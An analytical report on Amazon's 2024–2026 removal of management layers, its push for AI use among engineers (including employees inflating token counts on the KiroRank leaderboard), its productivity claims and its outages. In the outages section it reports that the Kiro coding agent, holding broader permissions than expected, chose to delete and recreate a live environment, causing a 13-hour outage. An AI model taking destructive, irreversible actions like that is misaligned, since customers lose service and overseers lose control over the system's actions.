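Holiday hiring distorts Amazon's headcount less than it might seem. Amazon planned to hire 250,000 seasonal workers in the United States in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). Yet its headcount fell slightly between September and December, probably because the official figure excludes temporary staff.

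The 17,000 to 18,000 jobs equal about 5% of Amazon's 2025 corporate workforce, but that workforce may have shrunk by less, because Amazon was still hiring, or by more, if it left other jobs empty when people resigned. Calculating the net change would require corporate headcounts from before and after the cuts. Galetti's figure for October 2025 appears to be net of hiring, but Amazon has given no net figure for 2026.

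## How is Amazon removing management layers, and does it work?

Amazon began removing management layers in the autumn of 2024, when Jassy told every part of the company to have more individual contributors for each manager. The company says it reached its target by March 2025, apparently in large part by merging teams and moving managers into jobs where they supervise nobody. Since October 2025 it has also cited the removal of layers as a reason for layoffs. Amazon has not shown that its teams now make decisions faster. Research on other companies suggests the outcome depends on how busy the remaining managers are and who takes over the decisions.

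### The target of September 2024

Jassy announced the target in a memo of 16 September 2024, in which he also ordered corporate staff back to the office five days a week. He wrote that Amazon had hired many managers as its teams grew rapidly, and had added layers in the process. As a result, he said, employees sat through "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings", more managers felt they had to review a proposal before it could move forward, and the people running a project were less inclined to recommend anything because they expected someone else to decide.

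Jassy argued that most decisions at Amazon are "two-way doors", the company's term for choices it can reverse. Long reviews make little sense for such decisions because mistakes are usually easy to undo. Jassy therefore asked each organisation under the s-team, Amazon's group of most senior executives, to raise its ratio of individual contributors to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. He expected that having fewer managers would remove layers and bring decisions closer to the employees who deal with customers. According to *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy hates bureaucracy* (Lake, 2024), a spokesperson later softened this, saying that the company wanted fewer layers but not necessarily fewer managers, and that some managers could take on bigger teams or other roles.

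Jassy also set up a "Bureaucracy Mailbox", an email address where employees could report needless rules and processes, and promised to read the messages himself. By November 2024 it had received more than 500 emails, and Amazon had acted on more than 150 of them (Shibu, *'I Hate Bureaucracy'*). The totals rose to almost 1,000 emails and more than 375 changes by April 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and to 1,500 emails and 455 changed processes by September 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *Amazon's CEO Wants His 1.5 Million Person Company*).

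On these figures, Amazon made about one change for every three emails over the first year, but that ratio fell. Between April and September 2025, it received roughly 500 emails and made at most 80 changes. Perhaps it dealt with the easy complaints first, or many of the later emails repeated earlier ones. The counts also don't measure how much time each change saved.

### What a 15% increase does to the number of managers and layers

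Suppose an organisation has 6,900 individual contributors and 1,150 managers, or six contributors per manager. If it raises that ratio by 15%, to 6.9, it needs only 1,000 managers, which is 13% fewer.

In October 2024, Morgan Stanley did much the same calculation for Amazon as a whole. Shibu reported that the bank assumed 7% of the workforce were managers and estimated that their number would fall by 13,834, from 105,770 to 91,936. At a cost of $200,000 to $350,000 per manager, the bank expected Amazon to save between $2.1 billion and $3.6 billion. Those savings equal nine months' cost for that many managers, so the estimate probably covers the rest of 2025 after the deadline.

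The starting figure of 105,770 managers is doubtful, at least for office staff. If all of them had been among Amazon's roughly 350,000 corporate employees, there would have been one manager for every 2.3 individual contributors. The figure either includes many warehouse managers or is much too high. The estimate shows what the target could mean under one assumption, not how many managers Amazon planned to dismiss.

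The number of layers depends on the span of control, which is the number of people who report directly to one manager. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI and the structure of organisations, calculates the number of workers at the bottom by multiplying together the spans at every layer of management. With a span of 6 throughout, the levels below the person at the top contain 6, 36, 216, 1,296 and 7,776 people, so 7,776 workers need five layers of management. With a span of 10, four layers are enough for 10,000 workers.

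| Span of control | Management layers, including the top | Individual contributors | Managers | Individual contributors per manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 7,776 | 1,555 | 5.0 |
| About 9.4 | 4 | About 7,800 | About 930 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 4 | 10,000 | 1,111 | 9.0 |

The ratio in the last column is lower than the span because it counts all managers, including those who supervise only other managers. Amazon set its target for this ratio.

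To remove one of its five layers and still reach about 7,800 people, this organisation would have to raise the average number of direct reports per manager from 6 to about 9.4. Its ratio of individual contributors to managers would then rise by about two-thirds, far more than 15%.

But real organisations are less regular. A manager may supervise only two other managers, each with a team of three, and merging those teams directly under the senior manager removes a layer for everyone in them. Meeting Amazon's target could therefore have shortened many chains of command without removing a layer across the whole company. That may be why Galetti was still announcing the removal of layers long after Amazon had met the target.

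### How Amazon raised the ratio

A company can raise the ratio by dismissing managers, turning managers into individual contributors, or hiring more individual contributors under its existing managers. The organisation with 6,900 individual contributors and 1,150 managers could meet a 15% target by dismissing 150 managers, converting 131, or hiring 1,035 more individual contributors. Conversion affects fewer managers than dismissal because each converted manager also adds an individual contributor.

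The best account of Amazon's methods comes from guidelines for the AWS sales team, which Business Insider obtained in January 2025. As Shibu described them, they required every manager to have at least eight direct reports, up from the six founder Jeff Bezos had required in 2017. They also told the team to pause hiring new managers. The team had hired more managers than entry-level employees in the previous few years and had become shaped more like a diamond than a pyramid. The guidelines also recommended moving some managers to individual contributor jobs with a lower pay range. Two AWS employees said this had already happened to several managers.

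Amazon did not confirm the guidelines, and they applied to one department. It is unknown whether other parts of the company have the same minimum of eight direct reports. The rule may also have had less effect than it seems, because only managers with fewer than eight had to change anything.

In March 2025 Amazon announced that it had reached the 15% goal. *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy Says the 'Way to Get Ahead' at Amazon* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the company had combined teams and moved some managers down a level, without mass layoffs. Amazon said there were several ways to raise the ratio "without eliminating roles", which leaves open whether it also eliminated some. It had cut about 200 jobs in its North American stores team that January and dozens in communications and sustainability, though nobody has firmly linked those cuts to the target.

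The evidence for the first six months suggests that Amazon raised the ratio mainly by merging teams and converting managers to individual contributors. No published figures show how much hiring below managers contributed. Pausing the hiring of managers would also have helped, since the ratio rises whenever a manager leaves and is not replaced.

Employees feared they would get fewer promotions as old career paths disappeared, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by TipRanks. Amazon replied that the change affected "a relatively small subset of employees". PYMNTS's *Amazon Employees Say Restructuring Leaves Fewer Opportunities to Advance* also quoted the company as saying that its internal surveys showed strong employee sentiment.

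Both sides could be right. In the worked example, the 150 managers are less than 2% of all staff, but about 900 people who reported to them would get a new manager, and there would be 13% fewer management jobs for anyone hoping to get one. Jassy told employees at a company meeting that "there's no award for having a big team", and that the best leaders got things done with the fewest people. Employees can also advance through Amazon's senior individual contributor jobs, but these suit people with deep technical skills better than people whose main skill is running a team.

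In 2026 Amazon also began testing new job titles at Ring and Blink, its home security companies. Reuters' *AI Turns Engineers and Project Managers into 'Builders'* (2026) reported that hundreds of product employees would become "builders" and their bosses "builder leads". Staff feared that losing titles such as "senior" would make promotions and pay rises harder to get. An Amazon spokesperson said that pay and promotion paths would stay the same. The new titles do not remove a layer, since builder leads still supervise builders. Zappos, a shoe retailer that Amazon owns, tried for several years to work without any hierarchy and then gave up.

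### From merged teams to layoffs

Amazon began linking the removal of layers to large layoffs in October 2025. Galetti described the aim of the January 2026 cuts as "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy" in a message Amazon published. Amazon uses "ownership" to mean that the people who do the detailed work feel responsible for its results and make decisions about it.

Some coverage took this to mean Amazon was dismissing only managers. Roytburg (2025), in *Everyone thinks AI is replacing factory workers*, wrote that the company had laid off 14,000 middle managers in October 2025. That can't be right, because only about 22% of the people on the Washington state list had manager titles. Reportify's *Internal Amazon data shows retail managers hardest hit by US job cuts*, citing internal data that Business Insider obtained, reports that managers at levels 5 to 7 held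 more than 78% of the eliminated roles, but many engineers and product specialists who supervise nobody are also at those levels.

Layoffs raise the ratio of individual contributors to managers only if managers lose their jobs at a higher rate. If there were six individual contributors per manager, managers would be 14% of staff, and a round in which 22% of those laid off were managers would raise the ratio somewhat. But the ratio of six is an assumption, and the 22% comes from counting job titles. Removing management layers does not explain the cuts of individual contributors in the same rounds.

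### Amazon's evidence of success

Jassy said in April 2025 that Amazon had exceeded the 15% target, Fortune reported. He did not give the starting ratio or the new one. That October, in Amazon's earlier layoff message, Galetti told employees that the results were already visible, "with teams moving faster and many Amazonians feeling more ownership".

This is weak evidence, because Galetti runs the department that helped carry out the programme and she gave no measure of speed. Amazon could have compared how long proposals waited for a decision before and after the change, or how many managers had to approve them. If it has made either comparison, it has not published the results.

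Meeting the target also doesn't guarantee the result Jassy wanted. A manager with two direct reports can become an individual contributor, move both people to a colleague's team and keep reviewing their work informally. This improves the ratio, but the same people still review each proposal.

### What researchers have found in other companies

Large American companies were removing management layers long before generative AI. *The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2006) used data on managers' job descriptions, reporting lines and pay at more than 300 large US companies. It found that, over time, significantly more positions reported directly to the chief executive, and fewer levels separated the chief executive from division heads.

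Competition seems to be one reason companies remove management layers. In *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, Guadalupe and Wulf followed large US companies from 1986 to 1999 and used trade liberalisation as a natural experiment. Freer trade increased competition for reasons unrelated to how the companies were organised, so the changes that followed were more likely to result from it. Companies under more competitive pressure removed positions between the chief executive and division managers, and more people reported directly to the chief executive.

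This supports part of Galetti's argument, that a company in a fast-changing market has reason to be flatter. It doesn't show that flattening made the companies more successful, and they may have flattened mainly to save money. The companies in the study also raised their division managers' pay, while the known pay change at AWS is a lower pay range for managers who lose their teams. Both studies covered the top of the hierarchy, whereas Amazon's target applies to managers at every level.

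The polling company Gallup is the largest recent source of evidence on ordinary teams. Its *Span of Control*, by Harter, reports that the average American manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier. A small number of very large teams accounted for most of the rise. The median stayed at about five or six, and 37% of managers had fewer than five people. A minimum of eight would therefore give an AWS sales manager a larger team than most American managers have, but not an extraordinary one.

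Harter also analysed 92,252 teams in 104 organisations across 46 countries. Among teams of up to 19 people, those with more engaged employees (more committed to their work) also had higher productivity and lower turnover. In teams of 20 or more, the link varied by industry. Harter concluded that teams of 12 or more can do well if they are engaged and well managed, and that badly managed teams struggle even when they are small. Because the analysis compares existing teams, it cannot show what happens to a team when its manager suddenly has to supervise several more people, as happened at Amazon.

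### Will decisions move down or up?

Removing management layers can speed up approvals. If five managers must approve a proposal in turn and each takes two days to reply, the answer takes ten days. With four managers, it takes eight. The employee who wrote the proposal also has one fewer person to satisfy and may feel more responsible for the result.

But the remaining managers have larger teams. A manager whose team grows from six people to nine receives 50% more requests, and if each reply now takes three days, four managers take twelve days. The change saves time only if managers let their teams make some decisions without review. Two-way doors are good candidates because a wrong choice can be corrected. Jassy clearly intended managers to delegate in this way, but giving them larger teams does not by itself make them do so.

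Decisions can also move upwards. In *Who Lives in the C-Suite?*, Guadalupe, Li and Wulf (2012) found that the number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive of a large US company had doubled since the mid-1980s. Most of the new positions went to functional managers, who run one activity such as finance across the whole company, rather than to general managers, who run a business. With more specialists reporting directly to them, chief executives could settle more questions at headquarters. The study measured who reported to whom, so this possibility would need checking at Amazon.

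The best-documented risk is that managers become overloaded. Harter found that 97% of American managers also do work besides managing, such as a technology manager writing code, and that this work takes a median of 40% of their time. Managers who spend more than 40% of their time on it are less engaged than others, and the problem gets worse as their teams grow. Harter warned that giving managers more direct reports without reducing this other work can weaken the day-to-day management of employees. Amazon wants small, frugal teams, which may make overload more likely because managers in such teams often have to do some of the detailed work themselves.

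Fortune (2026) argued that coaching and mentoring suffer first when a manager has twelve people instead of six, and that employees early in their careers lose the most because they depend on a manager to teach them the work. Some of these employees would become the next generation of managers. It is reasonable to expect that a manager with more people has less time for each, but Fortune did not measure how much coaching was lost.

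In seven Gallup studies with 44,025 responses, about seven in ten employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were highly engaged, whatever the size of their team. Only one in four of the others were engaged. Harter suggested that a weekly conversation of 15 to 30 minutes with each employee is enough. That would take a manager 1.5 to 3 hours a week for six people, 3 to 6 hours for twelve, and up to 12.5 hours for 25. A manager can fit in twelve conversations a week, but 25 would be hard to combine with much other work.

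There are two reasons to be cautious about this reply. Engaged employees may judge the same conversation more kindly, so the feedback may not cause all of the difference. Gallup also sells the tools for choosing and training managers that Harter's article recommends.

Harter found that having a larger team made little difference to managers' own engagement if they worked on site, but did more harm to it if they worked at home or split their week between home and the office. Jassy's order to return to the office may therefore have made larger teams easier to manage, though he gave other reasons for it.

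### Whether AI allows wider spans

In his September 2024 memo, Jassy mentioned generative AI only as an area of investment, not as a reason to have fewer managers. Galetti connected the two in October 2025, but only by arguing that AI is making business move faster. Supporters of flatter companies now often make a stronger claim, that AI can do part of a manager's job.

The reasoning for removing management layers, according to *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026), is that managers spend much of their time collecting information, scheduling meetings, tracking progress and keeping people informed, and AI agents can do many of these things continuously. Andy Williamson, who runs a training company, estimated that a mid-level manager can spend about a third of the week in meetings, mostly to coordinate people. If software took over half of that work, the manager would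 gain about a sixth of the week, which might be enough time to manage a few more direct reports.

Goldman also cited a survey of 15,000 professionals by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, in which about 41% said their company had reduced management layers in the previous year. This figure doesn't show how many of those companies had used AI to replace the managers' work. Williamson thought the biggest changes were still confined to companies with advanced technology.

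The most direct evidence is a 2025 study by Ewens and Giroud of more than 3,100 listed US companies, which found that companies reduced management layers after adopting AI. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites this result and models how far such a change could go. In its model, AI reduces the routine effort of coordinating each direct report, but some decisions about that person still need a human manager. If those decisions take 5% of a manager's time per person, a manager can never have more than 20 direct reports, however good the AI becomes. The 5% is an illustration, and the paper assumes that such a limit exists without measuring it.

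*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* also concludes that, under certain conditions, AI lets an organisation have fewer layers and wider average spans. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) presents a third model, in which workers pass difficult problems up to experts. As AI improves, spans in this model narrow at first, with fewer workers per expert. One reason is that AI takes over some of the workers' tasks, so the company needs fewer workers but about as many experts. Another is that less skilled workers who rely on AI may send more problems upwards. Spans widen only once AI is good enough to reduce the need for expert help. The paper therefore calls flattening a hierarchy before then "counterproductive", because problems and quality checks would pile up with too few experts.

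Amazon may be at either stage, and its teams may be at different stages. The models help identify what to look for, such as whether engineers with AI tools bring their managers more problems or fewer. None of them tests whether a manager with AI can supervise more people equally well, and Amazon has not published such a test. Ewens and Giroud come closest to testing this, but companies that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also lead them to remove managers.

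Managers also affect how much their teams use AI. In a US survey from early 2026, Gallup found that, apart from technical integration, the strongest predictor of whether employees used AI was whether their direct manager actively championed it. Cutting managers might therefore slow adoption, unless those who remain are more enthusiastic about AI than those who left. Their enthusiasm isn't guaranteed, since Gallup also found that the share of managers worldwide who were engaged in their work fell nine percentage points between 2022 and 2025, to 22%.

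## How does Amazon get its employees to use AI, and what has resulted?

Amazon gives employees AI tools, tracks who uses them and has set a target for weekly use among developers. Some employees responded by running pointless tasks to raise their scores, and in 2026 Amazon shut down a ranking based on AI use and told engineers that results mattered more than usage. The company reports that some teams now deliver software several times faster, but its best-known figures come from favourable comparisons. AI tools also played some part in at least two service outages, though Amazon disputes how much.

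### What an engineer does with Kiro

Amazon's main tool for programmers is Kiro, a coding agent that it released in July 2025 and also sells to other companies. Suppose a team wants customers to be able to pay for one order with two gift cards. According to Kiro's *Frontier engineering teams don’t just adopt AI tools*, a marketing page, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The engineer describes the feature in ordinary language. Kiro turns the description into written requirements, including the conditions the finished feature has to meet, and flags anything vague.
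2. Kiro examines the team's existing code, then proposes a design and a list of tasks in the order they need doing.
3. Agents write the code, the tests and the documentation. They follow "steering files", in which the team has written down its conventions.
4. Kiro checks the code against the requirements. One requirement might be that the amounts taken from the two cards always add up to the price of the order. Kiro would generate hundreds of random orders and look for one that breaks the rule.

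If a check fails, the agent changes the code and tries again, and the engineer reviews the result once everything passes. In the talk *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native*, Liguori (2026), an AWS engineer who works mostly on Kiro, said the written requirements matter because an agent that misunderstands a request can change code all over a project before anyone notices, and correcting a page of requirements takes much less work than fixing that code.

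Earlier AI assistants completed a line of code or answered questions in a chat. Liguori felt only 10% to 20% more productive with them, partly because engineers had to wait up to a minute for each reply, read it and give the next instruction. Amazon now wants engineers to set up work that agents can do alone for hours, with several agents running at once. Engineers who work this way write perhaps 1% or 2% of their code by hand.

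Using AI agents also creates new work for engineers. Some stay up late perfecting instructions so that an agent can run overnight, and switching between several agents is tiring. Junior engineers have had little practice reviewing other people's code and may find it harder than writing their own.

Amazon offers AI tools to other office staff too. MeshClaw, an in-house tool, lets employees create agents that sort email, post in Slack or release new code. In *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years*, Galetti (2026) described using AI to write 100,000 lines of code and said that the company designs its tools for people with or without a technical background. Galetti started out as a software developer, so this experience only partly tests that claim.

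### Which outside tools Amazon allows

In a November 2025 memo, Amazon told its engineers to favour Kiro, its own AI coding tool, over other companies' tools. Engineers could keep using the outside tools Amazon already supported, but it did not plan to support new ones, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Amazon also asked engineers for feedback to help improve its own products, so it had a commercial reason for the rule as well as a technical one.

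The rule restricted use of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Developers complained in early 2026 that they could not use Claude Code themselves, even though AWS was promoting it to customers through Bedrock, its service for running AI models. One asked why customers should trust a tool that Amazon had not approved for its own staff.

Amazon then relented, and Jim Haughwout, the vice president in charge of its internal software tools, announced that employees would get Claude Code and, a week later, OpenAI's Codex, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*. Both run on Amazon's own cloud, through Bedrock. A spokesperson said that teams were still "primarily using" Kiro and that 83% of engineers relied on it, Futurism reported. Because Amazon had steered engineers towards Kiro for months, that figure is a poor guide to which tool they prefer.

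### Targets, tracking and performance reviews

In his June 2025 memo, Jassy only asked employees to learn about AI and try it. By the spring of 2026, Amazon had a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, according to Financial Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. The target applies to developers as a group, so Amazon could still meet it if any one of them skipped a week. But a manager whose team falls below 80% has a reason to press the people who aren't using the tools.

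In February 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that managers at the company were using an internal system called Clarity to see which AI tools employees used and how often they used Kiro, Amazon's in-house AI tool. It also reported that Amazon considered AI use in personnel evaluations, including promotions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'*.

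Amazon has contradicted part of this. According to Tom's Hardware, the company told the Financial Times that usage statistics would not count in performance evaluations, but several employees believed that managers were watching the numbers anyway. Both could be right if no formula includes the statistics but managers see them and are influenced by them. The February report was also about AI use in general, and a promotion panel could ask what someone had achieved with AI without looking at usage statistics.

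The weekly target and the tracking system seem to be company-wide, at least for developers. Other pressure came from particular managers. One employee told 404 Media, a technology news site, that management had told them to use AI more. Amazon also had an internal ranking of employees by how much AI they used, called KiroRank. Fortune called it unofficial, while 404 Media described it as a company leaderboard. Amazon officially announced its closure, so by then the company was at least treating it as its own.

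### The employees' open letter

In late November 2025, before the rankings became news, a staff group called Amazon Employees for Climate Justice objected to this pressure in an open letter to Jassy and the s-team about the company's "warp-speed approach to AI development". The signatories wrote that managers now expected more output in less time and required them to build AI tools for wasteful purposes, while Amazon invested little in their careers. They also complained that Amazon was forcing them to use AI while preparing for a future in which it could discard them more easily.

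Their demands went well beyond working conditions:

- On energy, they wanted Amazon to power all its data centres with additional, local renewable energy around the clock, stop building custom AI that helps oil and gas companies drill faster, and publish a detailed plan for meeting its climate commitments.
- On employees' influence, they wanted working groups of non-managers with a real say over whether and how their organisations use AI, and over any layoffs or hiring freezes connected with it.
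- On the use of its products, they wanted no AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation.

More than 1,000 Amazon employees had signed the open letter when Paoli (2025) covered it for Fortune in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*. Kanchwala (2025), in *'Warp-Speed AI Approach Will Do Staggering Damage To Jobs & Earth'*, gave the number as 1,039 on 1 December. By April 2026, 1,235 employees had signed, and the letter had 4,034 supporters from outside the company.

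The published list gives signers' job titles instead of names. Software engineers are the most common, and there are also principal engineers, directors, recruiters, warehouse workers and delivery drivers, some of whom drive for contractors. The 1,235 signers are less than 0.1% of Amazon's total workforce, but signing a public letter against an employer during layoffs is risky, so the number is a poor measure of how many others agreed.

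### How employees inflated their scores

KiroRank counted tokens, which are small pieces of text, often words or parts of words. AI companies usually charge by the number of tokens their models read and write. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon employees were using MeshClaw to automate unnecessary tasks to raise their token counts, a practice known in the industry as "tokenmaxxing". One employee told the newspaper there was "so much pressure to use these tools", and another said that tracking created "perverse incentives".

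404 Media later spoke to employees who admitted cheating to climb the ranking, including the person whose managers had complained about low AI use. These accounts come from a handful of people, and nobody has published an estimate of how much of Amazon's AI use was pointless. On 12 May, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported an analyst's warning that the practice might turn AI use into a game.

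Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May and replaced it with a measure of how much software each team releases, according to the Miami Herald. Amazon said the ranking had achieved its aim of getting people to use AI. Several employees suspected it was closed because it was easy to cheat and wasted money. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," Fortune (2026) reported. His remark fits the employees' explanation better than the official one.

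Token counts are misleading because less efficient work can produce a higher count. Suppose two engineers use an agent to fix the same fault. One describes it clearly, and the agent uses 50,000 tokens. The other describes it vaguely, and the agent makes several mistakes and uses 500,000. The second engineer's count would be ten times as high for the same result, at ten times the cost. A weekly-use target is also flawed, because it counts someone who asks a chatbot one trivial question the same as someone who works with agents all week.

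Amazon's senior engineers made a similar argument in October. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) published a memo to software engineers and a new description of their job, focused on results for customers, the business and the team. Terkowitz called token counts, adoption rates and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" as measures, because engineers given them as targets might run up costs or write needlessly complicated software. The examples also included counting lines of code, a measure Galetti had used in a headline two months earlier.

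In the memo, Terkowitz told engineers who weren't yet using AI in their daily work to start as soon as possible or risk being left behind. Engineers who find that AI doesn't benefit their work should document why and explain it to a manager. Terkowitz called such a discovery "a finding, not a failing". This partly answers the open letter's complaint about wasteful uses, but it gives employees much less than the shared control that the signatories wanted.

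Amazon has not abandoned its counts of AI use. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Terkowitz argued the counts still correlate well with useful output. Terkowitz encouraged managers to compare the people at the 10th and 90th percentiles of AI use on their teams, asking why the lightest users use so little and whether the heaviest users produce more. Terkowitz also considered it appropriate for engineers to use these numbers, with care, when thinking about their careers, so an engineer could reasonably conclude that low usage still looks bad.

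The correlation is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Teams that adopted AI sooner may already have been more productive. And a count that tracked useful work when employees weren't competing over it may stop doing so once they know their managers care about it.

### How Amazon calculates its productivity gains

Amazon's claims of faster work rest mainly on three cases. In each, the result depends heavily on what the company chose to count.

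| Case | Amazon's figure | What Amazon compared | A different calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | Up to 20 times | Code changes per developer, from 2 a week to 40 | 24 to 36 times, from planned and actual labour |
| Prime Video | About 6 times | 556 code changes in a sprint, against a baseline of 96 | 3.75 times, from the revised schedule |
| Stores | 4.5 times (median) | Features released, against each team's own past, in the better half of teams | Probably about 3 times across all teams |

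The most dramatic case is Mantle, a new system that runs AI models for Bedrock customers. Amazon had estimated it would take 30 people 12 to 18 months. Six engineers built it in 76 days. That is about 15 months of one person's work instead of 360 to 540, a bigger gain than Amazon advertises. But the estimate, according to Liguori, included moving customers and models to the new system, while the 76 days covered only building it. Two of the six were also "distinguished engineers", one of Amazon's highest technical ranks, and the team built the system from scratch rather than changing an old one.

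In a ten-day sprint at Prime Video, six engineers worked on a ten-year-old payments system, with few meetings and no on-call duty. A senior engineer had spent the previous three weeks dividing the work into small, detailed tasks, which added about a quarter to the sprint's labour. Afterwards the team cut its estimate for the whole project, which was still unfinished, from 90 weeks to 24.

Kiro's marketing page puts the Prime Video gain at about six times and illustrates it with the shorter schedule, but 90 divided by 24 is only 3.75. The page also attributes the gain to three factors of 1.5 each, which multiply to about 3.4. One of these factors is uninterrupted time to concentrate, which comes from cancelling meetings rather than from AI. Without that factor, the gain would be 2.25 times, which is still large if it lasts in normal working conditions.

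The Bedrock and Prime Video figures both depend on commits, the individual code changes that an engineer saves to a shared project. An engineer can save the same work as one large commit or as ten small ones, and agents may divide it differently from people. Counts of code changes are among the measures that Terkowitz called deeply flawed.

The Stores pilot is better evidence. Amazon followed about 50 ordinary teams for most of a year as they did their usual work on existing software. According to HKU SPACE's *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development*, a repost of an AWS article, Amazon compared the number of features each team released per sprint (a short, fixed period of work) with the team's own history. Released features reach customers, so they are closer to useful work than tokens or commits are. One team now releases in an afternoon the kind of feature that used to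 take two weeks.

But the median of 4.5 times applies only to the better half of the teams. Liguori said the other half improved by less than three times, so a typical team in the whole pilot probably improved by about three times. The summary on AWS's blog page, *Artificial Intelligence*, includes the 4.5 figure but doesn't mention the other half. In the AWS article, the better half consists of 25 teams that adopted new working practices along with the tools, but Liguori described it as the teams with the strongest results. If Amazon chose the group by its results, the median was bound to be high.

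Amazon also did not randomly assign teams to the new practices, so the teams that reorganised their work may have had better engineers, more willing managers or simpler software. Features vary in size too, and teams that release smaller ones will seem faster. Even so, it would be surprising if none of the threefold gain were real, because the pilot was long and the teams were ordinary.

Nearly every team that Amazon interviewed became slower at first. Engineers had to write down knowledge they had previously passed on in conversation, make error messages clearer and build imitations of other services so that agents could test code on a laptop. Some teams changed programming languages to give agents better automatic feedback. The slow period lasted two weeks according to Kiro's marketing page and two months according to Liguori. In *Lessons from Transforming Teams to AI Native Workflows*,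 Cochran (2026), who works on Amazon's developer tools, pointed out that most AI success stories come from simple new projects, while large companies have old systems with slow tests and incomplete documentation.

Faster coding doesn't speed up the other stages of a project. Liguori described projects that once took 9 to 12 months to build and now take one or two. If a company still spends two months deciding whether to start and two more approving the launch, the total falls from between 13 and 16 months to five or six. The customer gets the product only about 2.6 times sooner, even though building it is at least six times faster. Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president for agentic AI, told GeekWire that the bottleneck was now specifying the right product and the tests for it. Faster coding therefore gives Amazon another reason to want fewer approvals, beyond the ones Jassy gave in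 2024.

Amazon offered more striking examples later in 2026. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) announced that thousands of agents had written every line of a program that imitates AWS on a developer's own computer. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported that an AWS team called Velocity Labs took an AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. These cases are good evidence of what agents can do with the right preparation, but they are less useful for judging the average Amazon team. In the summer of 2026 the company was still trying to extend the new practices to another 2,000 teams.

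Data from outside Amazon are less encouraging about AI at work in general. ActivTrak, which makes software that monitors employees' computer use, studied 164,000 workers and found that after they adopted AI tools, their time on email, messaging and chat more than doubled and their uninterrupted work fell by 9%. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, took this as a sign that AI was not reducing workloads. But ActivTrak covered many occupations besides programming, and it measured how people spent their time, not how much they produced. Its results are compatible with large gains in output, and they match Liguori's description of engineers who are busier while their agents work.

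### The outages of December 2025 and March 2026

A count of released features includes releases that break something. In mid-December 2025, AWS customers in part of mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, which tracks their cloud spending. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported in February that the outage lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro make some changes. Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" the tool ran in.

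Amazon replied that the cause was user error. According to The Decoder, it told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts. In a blog post, Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It added safeguards, including compulsory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems.

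Both explanations can be true. Kiro could not have deleted anything without the excessive permissions, and a person with those permissions could have made the same mistake. But if the Financial Times account is right, Kiro chose to delete the whole environment, and an engineer might well have chosen a less destructive fix. As companies let agents work longer without supervision, permission errors matter more because nobody is watching when the agents use those permissions.

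The newspaper also reported a second incident involving an AI tool. Amazon first said the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The first reply suggests that something did go wrong, perhaps in a system that only employees use.

The retail site had more serious trouble in March 2026. On 2 March shoppers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. On 5 March the site and app failed for nearly six hours, and Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders. Treadwell asked engineers to attend a normally optional weekly meeting on 10 March to discuss the problems. The briefing note described a "trend of incidents" over several months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related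 outages*. Roytburg, citing the same newspaper, wrote that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting.

Amazon answered that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting had involved AI tools, and none had involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This was probably the outage of 2 March, which NDTV linked to Q, another Amazon AI assistant, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents. According to the documents, the much larger failure of 5 March was caused by a change that someone had released without the formal approval process. If both explanations are right, about 98% of the orders lost in the two outages had no reported connection with AI.

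However, Amazon's answer covers only about a week of incidents, while the original note referred to a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Even if the company is right about that week, AI could have contributed to earlier failures. It is also unclear why someone removed the reference. They may have thought it was wrong, or merely embarrassing.

The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague to approve any change made with AI. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. But several outlets, citing internal documents, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to record each change in an internal tool and get two people to review it, and the code had to pass automatic reliability checks. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon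 imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* says these rules covered critical code changes whether or not engineers used AI. That would explain how Amazon could tighten its reviews and still deny making a special rule for AI.

The reset slowed releases on the systems where mistakes do the most damage. Treadwell called this "controlled friction" and said that Amazon would also invest in longer-lasting safeguards, both AI agents and fixed rules that always give the same answer. For those three months, more people checked the work of engineers on the affected systems, even as Amazon was cutting staff and trying to remove approvals elsewhere.

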